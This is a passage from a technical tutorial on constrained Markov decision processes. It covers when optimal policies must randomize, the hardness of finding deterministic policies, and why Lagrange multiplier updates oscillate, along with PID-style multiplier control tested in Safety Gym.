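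A schedule can sometimes replace randomization if the agent faces the same choice repeatedly, but not if it chooses only once. For one constraint on long-run average cost, Ross proved that a round-robin policy, which changes its actions over time without randomizing, is optimal. For example, an agent that repeatedly chooses between fast and slow can choose fast in two of every five rounds, which makes its average cost exactly 0.4.

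### Why policies tie at the best multiplier

For every multiplier λ, some deterministic policy maximizes the Lagrangian, but the optimal policy under the constraints may have to randomize. When it does, several policies must tie for the maximum at the optimal λ.

To see this, let π* be any optimal policy for the constrained problem and λ* any best multiplier. Then

L(π*, λ*) = J* − λ*(J_C(π*) − d) ≥ J* = g(λ*) ≥ L(π*, λ*).

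The first inequality holds because π* stays within the budget, the equality after it is strong duality, and the last inequality follows from the definition of the dual function. The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so every step is an equality. Therefore π* maximizes the Lagrangian at λ*, and λ*(J_C(π*) − d) = 0. So if λ* is positive, an optimal policy uses its whole budget.

So every constrained optimum also maximizes the Lagrangian, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues state in a proposition. At least one deterministic policy always maximizes the Lagrangian too. If every constrained optimum randomizes, that deterministic policy isn't a constrained optimum, even though it has the same Lagrangian value.

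When the optimal policy randomizes between two actions, infinitely many policies maximize the Lagrangian at the multiplier λ*. Both actions must be equally good at λ*, or the agent could raise the Lagrangian by always taking the better one, so any other split between them does just as well. The tutorial compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice wins nothing on average whatever she does. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper, and only an even mix protects her from any change in his strategy. Similarly, a constrained optimum must hold up even when the multiplier can change in response.

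The set of maximizers can be much larger than the set of optima, as in the fast/slow example, where every policy ties at λ = 1. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give a less trivial example, in which an agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can return to the base or stay. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available moves with a fair coin at every step is optimal and splits the agent's time equally among the three places.

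Here each multiplier sets the reward for time spent in its region. If both are below 1, the agent does best to visit the base every other step. If one is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent does best to stay in that multiplier's region forever. The fair-coin policy is optimal only when both multipliers equal 1, in which case all policies tie.

What separates the optima from the other maximizers is their cost. Beutler and Ross prove that if a policy π maximizes the Lagrangian at some λ ≥ 0 and its cost equals the budget exactly, then it is optimal. For any policy π′ within the budget,

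J(π′) ≤ L(π′, λ) ≤ L(π, λ) = J(π).

Combined with the result above, this means that when λ* is positive, the constrained optima are exactly the maximizers that spend the whole budget.

Beutler and Ross use this test to construct an optimal policy. As the multiplier increases, the cost of the policy that maximizes the Lagrangian never rises. If the cost equals the budget at some multiplier, a deterministic policy is optimal. Otherwise, the cost jumps from above the budget to below it at a critical multiplier, where two deterministic policies both maximize the Lagrangian, one with a cost above the budget and one with a cost below it. The agent can follow the first policy with probability q at each step and the second otherwise. Every such mixture also maximizes the Lagrangian at the critical multiplier, and its cost varies continuously with q, so some q makes the cost equal to the budget.

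In the one-step example, q is 0.4. In general q is harder to find, because the policy chosen at one step affects the agent's state at the next. Beutler and Ross warn that when a coin chooses the policy at each step, the long-run state frequencies are not the weighted average of the frequencies under the two policies.

### A coin at every visit or one draw per episode

The agent could instead use a mixture policy, drawing one deterministic policy at the start of the episode and following it throughout. *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* (Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, 2008) shows that a problem with m budgets has an optimal mixture of at most m + 1 deterministic policies. These policies can be ordered so that each differs from the next in only one state. With one budget, the mixture needs at most two policies, which differ in only one state.

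The probabilities in the two methods generally differ. Suppose an agent starts in a room where it can stay for another step or leave for good, and γ = 0.9. If it tosses a fair coin at every step, it spends a discounted 2/11 of its time in the room, and it chooses to stay for half of that, 1/11. A policy that always stays spends all its time in the room, so to match the coin-tossing policy, a mixture must draw the always-stay policy with probability only 1/11 and otherwise draw the one that leaves at once. In the general formula from Denardo and colleagues, the weight on the policy that always takes a given action in the state is the share of time the randomized policy spends taking that action there, divided by the share of time the deterministic policy spends in the state.

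These weights make the average reward and cost the same, but single episodes can look very different. Suppose the agent chooses between fast and slow 100 times in an episode, with no discounting and a budget of 40.

| How the agent chooses | Average cost | Episodes that cost more than 40 | Episodes that cost more than 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin at every step (fast with probability 0.4) | 40 | 46% | 1.7% |
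| Draws "always fast" with probability 0.4 at the start, otherwise "always slow" | 40 | 40% | 40% |
| Follows a schedule: fast on two steps in every five | 40 | 0% | 0% |

All three satisfy the expected-cost constraint and earn the same reward. The coin exceeds the budget of 40 slightly more often than the single draw, but usually by only a few units, whereas every expensive episode under the single draw costs 100. Whether this matters depends on what the budget is for. If each episode is a delivery and the cost is fuel, a company with thousands of deliveries may care only about the average. But if each episode is a patient and the cost is a radiation dose, the single draw gives 40% of patients two and a half times the intended dose.

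Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, object to expected-cost budgets because low-cost trajectories can offset high-cost ones in the average. They instead require that, after every history the agent might reach, its expected discounted future cost stay within a limit that depends on the current state. Suppose the fast/slow choice repeats forever and the limit is always 0.4/(1 − γ). An agent that tosses a coin at every step meets the limit exactly, because its expected future cost is always the same. An agent that draws once and repeats that choice forever violates the limit, because its expected future cost after drawing fast is 1/(1 − γ).

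Under this stricter constraint, the agent may need to know more than the current state to choose well. In one of Gan and Mandal's examples, an episode begins in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability and then moves to state 3, where the agent can earn a reward of 1 at a cost of 1. The limit on future cost is 0 in state 1 and 1 in the other two. A policy that depends only on the current state can never take the reward, because it would sometimes do so after starting in state 1 and break the limit there. A policy that remembers the starting state can take the reward whenever the episode starts in state 2, which is half the time.

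Gan and Mandal prove that finding even an approximately best memoryless policy is NP-hard. When the policy can use memory, their algorithm finds a nearly optimal one in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size), though that policy may exceed each limit by a small tolerance. *Efficient Algorithms for Planning with Participation Constraints* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2022) studies a similar constraint, in which a customer leaves a service as soon as their expected future benefit turns negative. It shows that the provider can lose an enormous amount by giving up either randomization or memory, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding an optimal policy when the number of steps is finite.

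### The case against randomizing, and the price of avoiding it

According to the tutorial, it can be hard to persuade people to accept randomization. If a website chooses at random what each visitor sees, people will ask who is accountable and how to explain the outcome. Recording the random numbers would make a decision reproducible but would not answer either question. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. He argues that deterministic policies are more predictable, are easier to implement, and help several agents coordinate.

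A designer can reduce erratic lane changes by penalizing each one, or by having the car draw one policy at random for each trip, though the second option risks putting whole trips over budget. The accountability problem is harder to avoid, since two people in identical situations may receive different treatment purely by chance.

A deterministic policy avoids this but may earn less. How much less depends on whether it can use memory. In the 100-step example, a deterministic policy that uses only the current state must always choose slow, and earns 0. One that also counts the steps can follow the schedule in the table and earn 40, as much as any randomized policy.

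The best deterministic policy is also harder to find. The linear program finds the best randomized policy efficiently, but *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (Feinberg, 2000) proves that finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard. The proof uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether some round trip through a network of one-way roads visits each of N towns exactly once. Nobody knows an efficient general method for solving it.

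To turn it into a constrained MDP, let the towns be states and the roads be actions. The agent receives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 each time it leaves its home town, where it starts. A deterministic policy that first returns home after k steps will repeat the same loop forever, so its total reward and total cost are both

1 + γᵏ + γ²ᵏ + … = 1/(1 − γᵏ).

If the budget is 1/(1 − γᴺ), any loop with fewer than N steps returns home too often and exceeds it. A policy that never returns home stays within the budget but earns only 1. To earn more than 1, the agent needs a loop through all N towns, so finding the best deterministic policy would show whether such a loop exists. The tutorial uses the same construction, with two constraints that fix the total exactly, to show that even checking whether any deterministic policy is feasible can be NP-hard. Randomized policies avoid this difficulty because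 they can mix short loops with routes that never return.

NP-hardness does not rule out good approximations. McMahan gives a polynomial-time algorithm for problems with a finite number of steps. The algorithm either correctly reports that no deterministic policy meets the budget, or finds one that does, with reward within ε of the best. These policies may use memory. The main difficulty is that the budget applies to an average, so how much of it the agent can use in rain depends on how much it would have used in dry weather.

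McMahan therefore reverses the problem and looks for the lowest-cost policy that earns at least a required reward v. At each step, the agent picks an action and sets a new requirement for every possible next state, so that the immediate reward plus the average of the new requirements is at least v. Each state then has its own requirement, and the algorithm can work backward from the last step. Choosing the requirements is as hard as the knapsack problem, an NP-hard problem about packing the most value into a limited space, so the algorithm rounds them down to a coarse grid. Lower requirements are easier to meet, so rounding can reduce the reward slightly but can't push the policy over budget.

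The bound on the running time grows with the seventh power of the number of steps and the fifth power of the number of states, so doubling the number of steps multiplies the bound by 128. The guarantee also holds only if the largest reward is moderate. A second version allows larger rewards if none is negative, and guarantees a fixed percentage of the best reward. The method handles a single constraint, on either the expected cost or the cost of every trajectory. It does not handle a chance constraint, for which even approximation is provably hard.

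The best deterministic policy is also significantly harder to find than the best randomized one in some problems without a cost budget. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) gives an example in which an agent must prepare for a limited number of unfavorable changes to its rewards or transition probabilities. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for finding a deterministic policy can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimum in general. But in a special case with two stages and one changed reward, an approximation algorithm achieved more than 91% of the optimum in every numerical test.

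## Why the multiplier oscillates and overshoots

Strong duality guarantees that a suitable price on the cost exists, but a training run has to find it while the policy is still changing. After each estimate of the policy's cost, the standard rule adjusts the multiplier by

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where η is the multiplier's learning rate. *CSPO* (2026) describes this as the canonical first-order approach for constrained MDPs. Each update adds η times the current excess over the budget. As long as λ stays above zero, it therefore equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all past excesses, with shortfalls counted as negative.

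Stooke and colleagues point out that this is integral control, in which a controller sets its output from the accumulated error. A heater controlled this way raises its power every minute that the room is too cold and lowers it every minute that the room is too warm. Its power peaks when the room reaches the right temperature, so the room overheats. The multiplier overshoots for the same reason. If the cost is 10 above the budget for 50 updates and η = 0.01, λ has risen by 5 by the time the cost is back at the budget. It returns to its earlier value only after later policies have come in under the budget by a total of 500.

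*On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez et al., 2024) describes the resulting cycle. Training largely ignores the constraint while λ is too small, then enforces it more strictly than required once λ is too large. The paper also discusses an earlier remedy that resets λ to zero as soon as the constraint is strictly satisfied. This avoids waiting for λ to decrease slowly, but λ has to be positive at the optimum when the budget binds there, and a single cost estimate that is low by chance can trigger the reset.

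The running sum also implies a minimum amount of violation, whatever algorithm trains the policy. λ can rise only while the cost exceeds the budget, so if it starts at zero, the excesses must add up to at least λ*/η before it reaches the best multiplier λ*. With λ* = 1 and η = 0.01, the minimum is 100 units of excess cost, summed over updates. Starting at λ₀ > 0 lowers the minimum to (λ* − λ₀)/η.

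The multiplier can overshoot and still settle eventually. Whether it does depends on how the policy responds to λ, and it can fail to settle with either a complete or a gradual response.

### Switching between policies

Suppose the agent finds the best policy for the current λ before every update. In the fast/slow example with a budget of 0.4, that means always fast when λ is below 1 and always slow when it is above 1. Fast exceeds the budget by 0.6, so λ rises by 0.6η. Slow falls short of it by 0.4, so λ falls by 0.4η. Here is what happens with η = 0.1 and a starting value of 0.95:

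| Round | λ | Best policy | Cost | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | Fast | 1 | +0.06 |
| 2 | 1.01 | Slow | 0 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 0.97 | Fast | 1 | +0.06 |
| 4 | 1.03 | Slow | 0 | −0.04 |
| 5 | 0.99 | Fast | 1 | +0.06 |
| 6 | 1.05 | Slow | 0 | −0.04 |
| 7 | 1.01 | Slow | 0 | −0.04 |

Round 7 starts with the same multiplier as round 2, so the pattern repeats, with fast in two rounds out of every five. The long-run share of fast, f, is 0.4 for any η. This is because λ stays in a narrow band, so its rises and falls must balance, which gives 0.6f = 0.4(1 − f). On average the agent behaves like the optimal policy, but the policy it uses in any single round either exceeds the budget by 0.6 or earns no reward.

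A smaller η keeps λ closer to 1, between 1 − 0.4η and 1 + 0.6η, but the policy still jumps between the same two extremes. The oscillation persists because the dual function has a corner at λ = 1, where its slope changes from −0.6 to 0.4. Each update moves λ downhill by η times the slope, and the size of the slope does not shrink toward zero near the corner. Lu and colleagues trace such corners to multipliers where more than one policy is best, since the dual function may not be differentiable there.

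*Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Onyejizu et al., 2024) bounds the gap between the best dual value found and the minimum D* of the dual function when η is fixed. The bound has three terms: one proportional to 1/(ηK) after K updates, one proportional to η, and the average error in optimizing the policy. Lowering η therefore reduces the second term but requires more updates to shrink the first. Even when the dual value is accurate, the policy may be bad. In the fast/slow example, the dual function at λ = 0.99 is 0.406, very close to its minimum of 0.4, but the best policy for that λ always chooses fast, which uses two and a half times the budget.

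### Lag between the price and the policy

Deep reinforcement learning agents rarely optimize the policy fully between updates. They take some gradient steps and then adjust λ again, so the policy is always catching up with the price. In the fast/slow example, the slope of the Lagrangian in p, the probability of fast, is 1 − λ. If p moves at this rate and the steps are very small, then

p′ = 1 − λ,

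λ′ = α(p − 0.4),

where the prime means the rate of change over training time, and α is the speed of the multiplier relative to the policy. Write x = p − 0.4 and y = λ − 1 for the distances from the solution. Then x′ = −y and y′ = αx, and combining them gives

x″ = −αx.

This is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. It oscillates forever with a period of 2π/√α, which is about 63 time units for α = 0.01. If training starts at p = 0.6 and λ = 1, one cycle looks like this:

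| Time | p (equal to the cost) | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6, the highest | 1.00, rising |
| 16 | 0.4, falling | 1.02, the highest |
| 31 | 0.2, the lowest | 1.00, falling |
| 47 | 0.4, rising | 0.98, the lowest |
| 63 | 0.6, the highest | 1.00, rising |

The multiplier λ peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost, because it keeps rising until the cost falls back to the budget. The policy then keeps becoming more cautious until λ falls back to 1. The cost is therefore never at the budget when λ is at 1. λ stays within 2% of 1, yet the cost ranges from half the budget to one and a half times the budget.

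A more typical run starts with λ = 0 and a policy that maximizes reward alone, so p = 1. The agent then chooses fast every time until λ reaches 1, which takes 167 time units. The total excess is 0.6 × 167 = 100, the minimum calculated above. Over the next 23 time units p falls to 0, but by then λ is about 1.04, and it takes another 11 time units to fall back to 1. From then on, p swings between 0 and 0.8, so the cost repeatedly reaches twice the budget. Changing α changes the period and the size of the swings in λ, but p covers the same range.

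Lu and colleagues saw a similar oscillation in an experiment that was essentially the fast/slow choice with a budget of 0.3. They trained the policy for 1,000 rounds with Ding and colleagues' natural policy gradient algorithm, updating the policy and the multiplier together. The optimal policy chooses the rewarding action with probability 0.3, but the algorithm's policies kept oscillating.

Training takes finite steps, which can make the oscillations grow. Suppose each round updates both quantities at once from their old values, so that x becomes x − y and y becomes y + αx. Expanding the squares shows that each step multiplies αx² + y², which stays constant on the smooth orbit, by 1 + α. The distance from the solution, measured by the square root of this quantity, therefore grows by a factor of √(1 + α) per step. For α = 0.01 this is only 0.5% per step, but it compounds to about 37% per cycle.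 The distance grows because each step moves along a tangent to the orbit and ends slightly outside it. The spiral widens until p reaches 0 or 1.

Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved the corresponding result for a game in which one player minimizes the product of two numbers and the other maximizes it. They were studying image generators that train by competing against a second network and often fail to settle for the same reason. They also showed that if the second player responds to the first player's new move instead of the old one, the orbit stays bounded but still does not converge. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) gives a matching result for games in many dimensions, provided the steps are not too large.

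Sohrabi and colleagues point out that updating λ and then the policy, instead of both at once, requires no extra gradient computation in a Lagrangian problem. The gradients of reward and cost do not depend on λ, so the algorithm can measure the cost, update λ, and then use the new value to combine the gradients it already has. Alternating the updates removes the outward spiral from the example, but the oscillation remains.

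### Where damping comes from

A real spring comes to rest because of friction. In the late 1980s, Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, worked out what plays the role of friction when a multiplier enforces a constraint. Let θ be the parameters of the policy, let f = −J be the negative of the reward, and let g = J_C − d be the excess cost. With very small steps, the updates become

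θ′ = −∇f − λ∇g,

λ′ = αg,

where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to θ. Differentiating the first equation over time and substituting the second gives

θ″ + Aθ′ + αg∇g = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

Here ∇² denotes the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. The damping matrix A is the Hessian of the Lagrangian with its sign reversed, because f is something to minimize. The last term is the spring, which pulls the parameters toward g = 0. (The analysis is for a constraint that must hold exactly, but a budget with a positive multiplier behaves in the same way near the solution.)

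Platt and Barr then follow the energy of the system, ½|θ′|² + ½αg², which changes at the rate −θ′ᵀAθ′. If A is positive definite, the energy falls whenever the parameters are moving. As long as the parameters and the multiplier stay bounded, the system then settles at a point that meets the constraint. If A is zero, the energy never changes. This is the case in the fast/slow example, where the reward and cost are both linear in p. Platt and Barr met the same problem when they used their method to decode noisy signals, where the linear objective led to an undamped oscillation.

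A small change to the example adds friction. Let the agent choose a speed v between 0 and 1, with reward v − v²/2, so that each increase in speed is worth less than the one before, and cost v. The policy now follows v′ = 1 − v − λ, which leads to

v″ + v′ + α(v − 0.4) = 0.

The middle term is the damping. For a general problem with one parameter, let a be the curvature of the reward and c the rate at which the cost changes with the parameter. *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (Baelde, 2026) shows that the loop oscillates when α, the multiplier's step size divided by the policy's, exceeds a²/(4c²). In the speed example this threshold is 1/4. The speed settles without oscillating at α = 0.01, but at α = 1 it oscillates, with each cycle about 3% as large as the one before. At α = 100, each cycle is 73% as large as the one before.

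Constrained MDPs often lack this helpful curvature. When the optimal policy must randomize, several policies tie at the best multiplier, so the Lagrangian is flat along the path between them and provides no damping there. The curvature can even have the wrong sign. In the corridor with two junctions, where reward and cost both equal pq, the damping matrix has eigenvalues 1 − λ and λ − 1. Unless λ = 1, one eigenvalue is negative, and motion in that direction gains energy. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) notes that in non-convex problems the matrix may fail to be positive definite even at a constrained optimum, and that ordinary gradient updates cannot reach some of these optima.

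### Step sizes and noisy costs

Convergence proofs usually assume that the multiplier changes much more slowly than the policy, so the policy has time to adapt to a nearly constant multiplier. Baelde compared this assumption with the default settings of three reference implementations and found that the multiplier's learning rate was 117 to 167 times the policy's. The difference in speed is smaller than these ratios suggest, because the programs take many policy steps for each multiplier step, but in the theory the multiplier has the smaller learning rate.

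A slow multiplier leaves the constraint violated for longer, which is the practical reason to use a fast one. But according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a multiplier that reacts too aggressively makes the policy overly conservative. Slowing the multiplier also does not stop the oscillation unless there is some curvature to provide damping. In the fast/slow example, it only lengthens the cycle, and if the policy has time to adapt fully between updates, the agent goes back to switching.

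The best learning rate for the policy also depends on λ. Chen and colleagues trained a simulated car with the multiplier fixed at 1 and then at 5. With λ = 1, a policy learning rate of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003, which left the cost above its limit of 10, but with λ = 5 the smaller rate worked better. A larger multiplier makes the Lagrangian steeper and more sharply curved, so the same learning rate produces a bigger and riskier step. When λ swings widely during training, no constant rate suits the whole run. Stooke and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing the objective by 1 + λ, both in their own method and in the ordinary Lagrangian method.

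So far the updates have used the exact expected cost, but an agent can only estimate it from a limited number of episodes. In the fast/slow example, even the perfect policy, p = 0.4, has a cost of either 0 or 1 in each episode. If the agent updates λ after every episode, λ moves by 0.6η or −0.4η, as in the switching example, and this makes p drift away from 0.4. The errors also accumulate, because λ is a running sum. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 5 and η is 0.01, the errors from 100 updates would typically shift λ by about 0.5 if the policy did not respond. When the policy does respond, the errors add to the oscillation, which does not die out without damping.

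Averaging the cost over recent steps reduces the noise but adds delay. Baelde measured this trade-off with a small constrained agent trained by soft actor-critic, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm. A 10-step average cut the damping ratio, a measure of how quickly oscillations die out, from 0.063 to 0.034.

Baelde used the same agent to show how delay can sustain an oscillation when the environment itself changes. The cost of a given action rose and fell by 40% in a regular cycle. The multiplier responded to recent costs, but the policy learned from a cost estimate that averaged over many cycles and so missed the variation. When the multiplier was about 100 times as fast as the policy, and the environment's cycle was about half as long as the training loop's natural period, the multiplier fell into a large oscillation in all 10 runs. This happened in none of 10 runs with a multiplier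 about 10 times as fast as the policy, and in none of 75 runs in which the policy's cost estimate followed the cycle. The mechanism resembles pushing a swing, where small, well-timed pushes build up a large motion.

### Oscillations in simulated robots

Stooke and colleagues tested the standard update, which uses integral control alone, in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move among hazards. In most environments, the cost oscillated, or overshot its limit and settled slowly. In one task with a four-legged robot and a cost limit of 200, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter cycle apart, as the spring equation predicts.

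They then varied the multiplier's learning rate over several orders of magnitude in a harder task with the same robot and a cost limit of 50. As the rate increased, the oscillations in cost became shorter and smaller and eventually disappeared, but the return fell at high rates. The learning rate had similar effects in three other combinations of robot and task.

In the task with the limit of 200, the cost oscillated at a learning rate of 0.001 but not at 0.1. At the higher rate, however, the multiplier fluctuated so much that the weight on cost, λ/(1 + λ), repeatedly reached its extremes during the first 500 iterations. Reward has almost no effect on training when this weight is near 1, and cost has almost none when it is near 0. Stooke and colleagues attribute the lower return to these fluctuations, which left the agent little chance to improve its reward steadily.

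The shorter period at higher learning rates fits the formula 2π/√α, but Baelde calls the smaller swings an unresolved puzzle, because his analysis suggests that a faster multiplier should make the loop easier to disturb. He conjectures that the disturbances come from the policy's improvement, which proceeds at a certain pace. A very fast multiplier would oscillate too quickly for these disturbances to excite it. If so, the swings should grow and then shrink as the learning rate rises, but nobody has tested this yet.

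The frictionless spring offers another possible explanation. If λ starts out off by y, the cost in the fast/slow example swings by y/√α on either side of the budget, so making the multiplier 100 times as fast shrinks this swing tenfold. If the cost starts out off by x, the multiplier swings by x√α, so the same change makes that swing ten times as large. Both effects match what Stooke and colleagues saw, a steadier cost and larger swings in the multiplier, although the model has one parameter and their policies were neural networks.

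*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists oscillation near the constraint boundary and sensitivity to the relative step sizes of the policy and multiplier as common weaknesses of the standard method.

### Violations during training

An unsafe policy that appears halfway through training does no damage in a simulator, but on a robot that learns on real hardware it can break a part or injure a bystander. Stooke and colleagues therefore set the goal of reaching a good final policy while keeping every policy along the way within the budget. The standard update cannot achieve this if λ starts below its best value, because it raises λ only when a policy violates the constraint.

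Oscillation also makes the final policy depend on when training stops. In the fast/slow example, p swings between 0 and 0.8 and the cost is above the budget half the time, so a run stopped at an arbitrary moment has an even chance of ending with an unsafe policy. This problem would not be visible in a log of the average cost, because the average over a full cycle is exactly 0.4.

A designer could leave a safety margin by training with a stricter budget. With a training budget of 0.2, p would eventually swing between 0 and 0.4, so every later policy would meet the real budget of 0.4. But the average reward would be only 0.2, half of what the best policy earns. At the start, with λ = 0 and α = 0.01, the agent would still choose fast every time for 125 time units, compared with 167 when training with the real budget.

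## Damping the multiplier with PID control

The standard update sets the multiplier from the accumulated excess alone, which is the I in PID. Stooke and colleagues add the other two letters: a proportional term that responds to the present excess, and a derivative term that responds to how fast the cost is rising. The designer picks three gains, K_P, K_I and K_D, none of them negative, and starts a running sum I at zero. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm estimates the cost J_C and goes through five steps:

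1. Compute the excess, Δ = J_C − d.
2. Compute the rise since the last estimate, ∂ = max(0, J_C − J_prev).
3. Update the sum, I ← max(0, I + Δ).
4. Set the multiplier, λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).
5. Store J_C as J_prev, and train the policy with the new λ.

With K_P and K_D at zero, this is the standard update with learning rate K_I. Here is a short run with a limit of 25, gains of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.1 (in the order P, I, D) and a previous cost of 20:

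| Cost | Δ | ∂ | I | λ | λ from the sum alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 35 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 2.60 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 15 | 5 | 25 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 5 | 0 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 20 | −5 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The full rule gives its largest λ while the cost is rising fastest. With the sum alone, λ peaks two rows later, when the cost is already falling, and it still penalizes the policy after the cost is back within the limit.

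All three clippings occur in this run. In the first row the sum would be −5, but the algorithm holds it at zero. Otherwise the sum would become very negative during a long stretch under budget, and the policy could later exceed the budget for just as long before the integral term reacted. In the fourth row the cost falls by 10 but ∂ is clipped to zero, so the derivative term opposes increases in cost without slowing decreases. In the last row the terms add up to −0.25, but λ is set to zero because a negative multiplier would reward the agent for incurring cost.

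The policy then follows the gradient of (J − λJ_C)/(1 + λ). Dividing by 1 + λ makes the weights on reward and cost add up to 1 (0.28 and 0.72 at λ = 2.6), so a huge λ can't produce a huge step. Stooke and colleagues also train separate value estimates for reward and cost, because λ may now jump between batches and each jump would make a single estimate of r − λc out of date.

The present excess and its rate of change are much noisier than a long sum, so the experiments smooth both. The proportional signal is a moving average that keeps 95% of its old value at each iteration. The derivative compares costs 15 iterations apart.

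### Friction for the oscillator

The fast/slow example with gradual policy updates behaved like a weight on a frictionless spring. Suppose λ now includes a proportional term with gain β, so that λ′ = α(p − 0.4) + βp′. With x = p − 0.4 as before, the equation becomes

x″ + βx′ + αx = 0.

The middle term is friction, and its strength is exactly the proportional gain. The oscillation disappears once β reaches 2√α, the critical value, which is 0.2 for α = 0.01. The table shows p over one period of the undamped cycle, starting again from p = 0.6 and λ = 1:

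| Time | β = 0 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.2 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 16 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 31 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| 47 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| 63 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Too much friction slows convergence. With β = 1, the cost never falls below the budget, but more than half of the original excess remains after 63 time units. The proportional term can't replace the integral term. At the solution λ must equal 1, and a purely proportional rule gives λ = 1 only when the cost exceeds the budget by 1/β. Under that rule with β = 5, p would stay at 0.6 forever.

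For a policy with many parameters, Stooke and colleagues show that the proportional term changes the damping matrix from A to A + β∇g∇gᵀ, where g is again the excess cost. The added matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so it can't make the damping worse, but it acts only on motion that changes the cost. In the corridor with two junctions, when p = q, it damps a move that raises both probabilities together, but not a move that raises one and lowers the other by the same amount, since this leaves the cost pq unchanged to first order.

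An older way to get the same friction is a quadratic penalty, which subtracts (c/2)(J_C − d)² from the Lagrangian. Platt and Barr had already shown that it adds c∇g∇gᵀ to the damping matrix, along with a term cg∇²g that may have either sign. Stooke and colleagues count the second term as a drawback that their rule avoids, but the difference is only in the bookkeeping. The gradient of the penalized objective is

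∇J − [λ + c(J_C − d)] ∇J_C,

so the policy faces a price of λ plus c times the present excess. That is the proportional-integral rule with K_P = c. The same curvature term is present in their version too, hidden inside A, because A contains λ and their λ includes the proportional part. The title of *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* refers to this equivalence. What the PI form offers is convenience, since the designer changes one line that sets λ and leaves the policy's objective alone.

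In the fast/slow example, the derivative term instead divides the speed at which p rises by 1 + K_D and leaves the speed at which p falls unchanged. When only the integral and derivative terms are active and an untrained agent starts out slow and learns to be fast, the sum stays at zero until p passes 0.4. Because p is rising more slowly at that point, it overshoots less. As long as p stays below 1, the overshoot shrinks by a factor of √(1 + K_D), so a gain of 3 halves it.

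### The Safety Gym experiments

Stooke and colleagues combined their rule with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, and tuned the gains by hand. The four main tasks in Safety Gym ranged from driving a point-like robot to goals, with a cost limit of 25, to pressing buttons with a four-legged, 12-joint robot, with a limit of 200. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps. They tried proportional gains of 0, 0.25 and 1, with integral gains K_I spanning several orders of magnitude.

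The experiments measured safety during learning by summing the excess cost over all training iterations, counting iterations within the budget as zero. Safe iterations therefore never offset unsafe ones, as they can in the algorithm's running sum. On all four tasks, proportional control lowered the total for every K_I below about 0.1. Above that, the integral term was fast enough to dominate.

More importantly, proportional control improved the trade-off between return and constraint violation. A large K_I on its own suppressed oscillations but reduced return. In a goal task with the four-legged robot and a limit of 50, adding proportional control removed most of the oscillation at any K_I above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high up to a K_I of about 0.1. Some of these runs combined a high return with a small total violation, which the standard update did not achieve at any K_I. The multiplier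 was also steadier than under fast integral control.

Adding a derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in the button task, with or without proportional control, and made the cost approach its limit more slowly. In two further tests, the researchers raised the limit partway through training, from 10 to 35 for the point robot and from 50 to 100 for a car, and the derivative term again slowed the rise in cost. A slower rise gives anyone monitoring the system more time to intervene.

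Multiplying all rewards by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the best multiplier 10 times as large, so unchanged gains are effectively 10 times too weak. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's length to the cost gradient's, which makes the two contribute equally at λ = 1. When they trained the point robot with rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10, the three runs differed greatly without the correction but were nearly identical with it.

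These results come from one simulator, with four runs per setting in the main comparison, and gains chosen by the method's inventors.

### Why momentum makes matters worse

Machine learning has a familiar remedy for erratic gradient steps, which is momentum: each step keeps a fraction m of the previous one. Sohrabi and colleagues explain why it fails for multipliers. Their update, called νPI, is a PI rule with a moving average ξ of the excess e in the proportional term:

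ξₜ = νξₜ₋₁ + (1 − ν)eₜ,

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + κᵢeₜ + κₚ(ξₜ − ξₜ₋₁),

with λ held at or above zero. When ν = 0 the last bracket is just the change in the excess. If κₚ also equals κᵢ, the step is κᵢ(2eₜ − eₜ₋₁), which is the optimistic gradient method, known for calming two-player games. In that case λ falls as soon as the excess has more than halved since the last update, even though the policy is still over budget.

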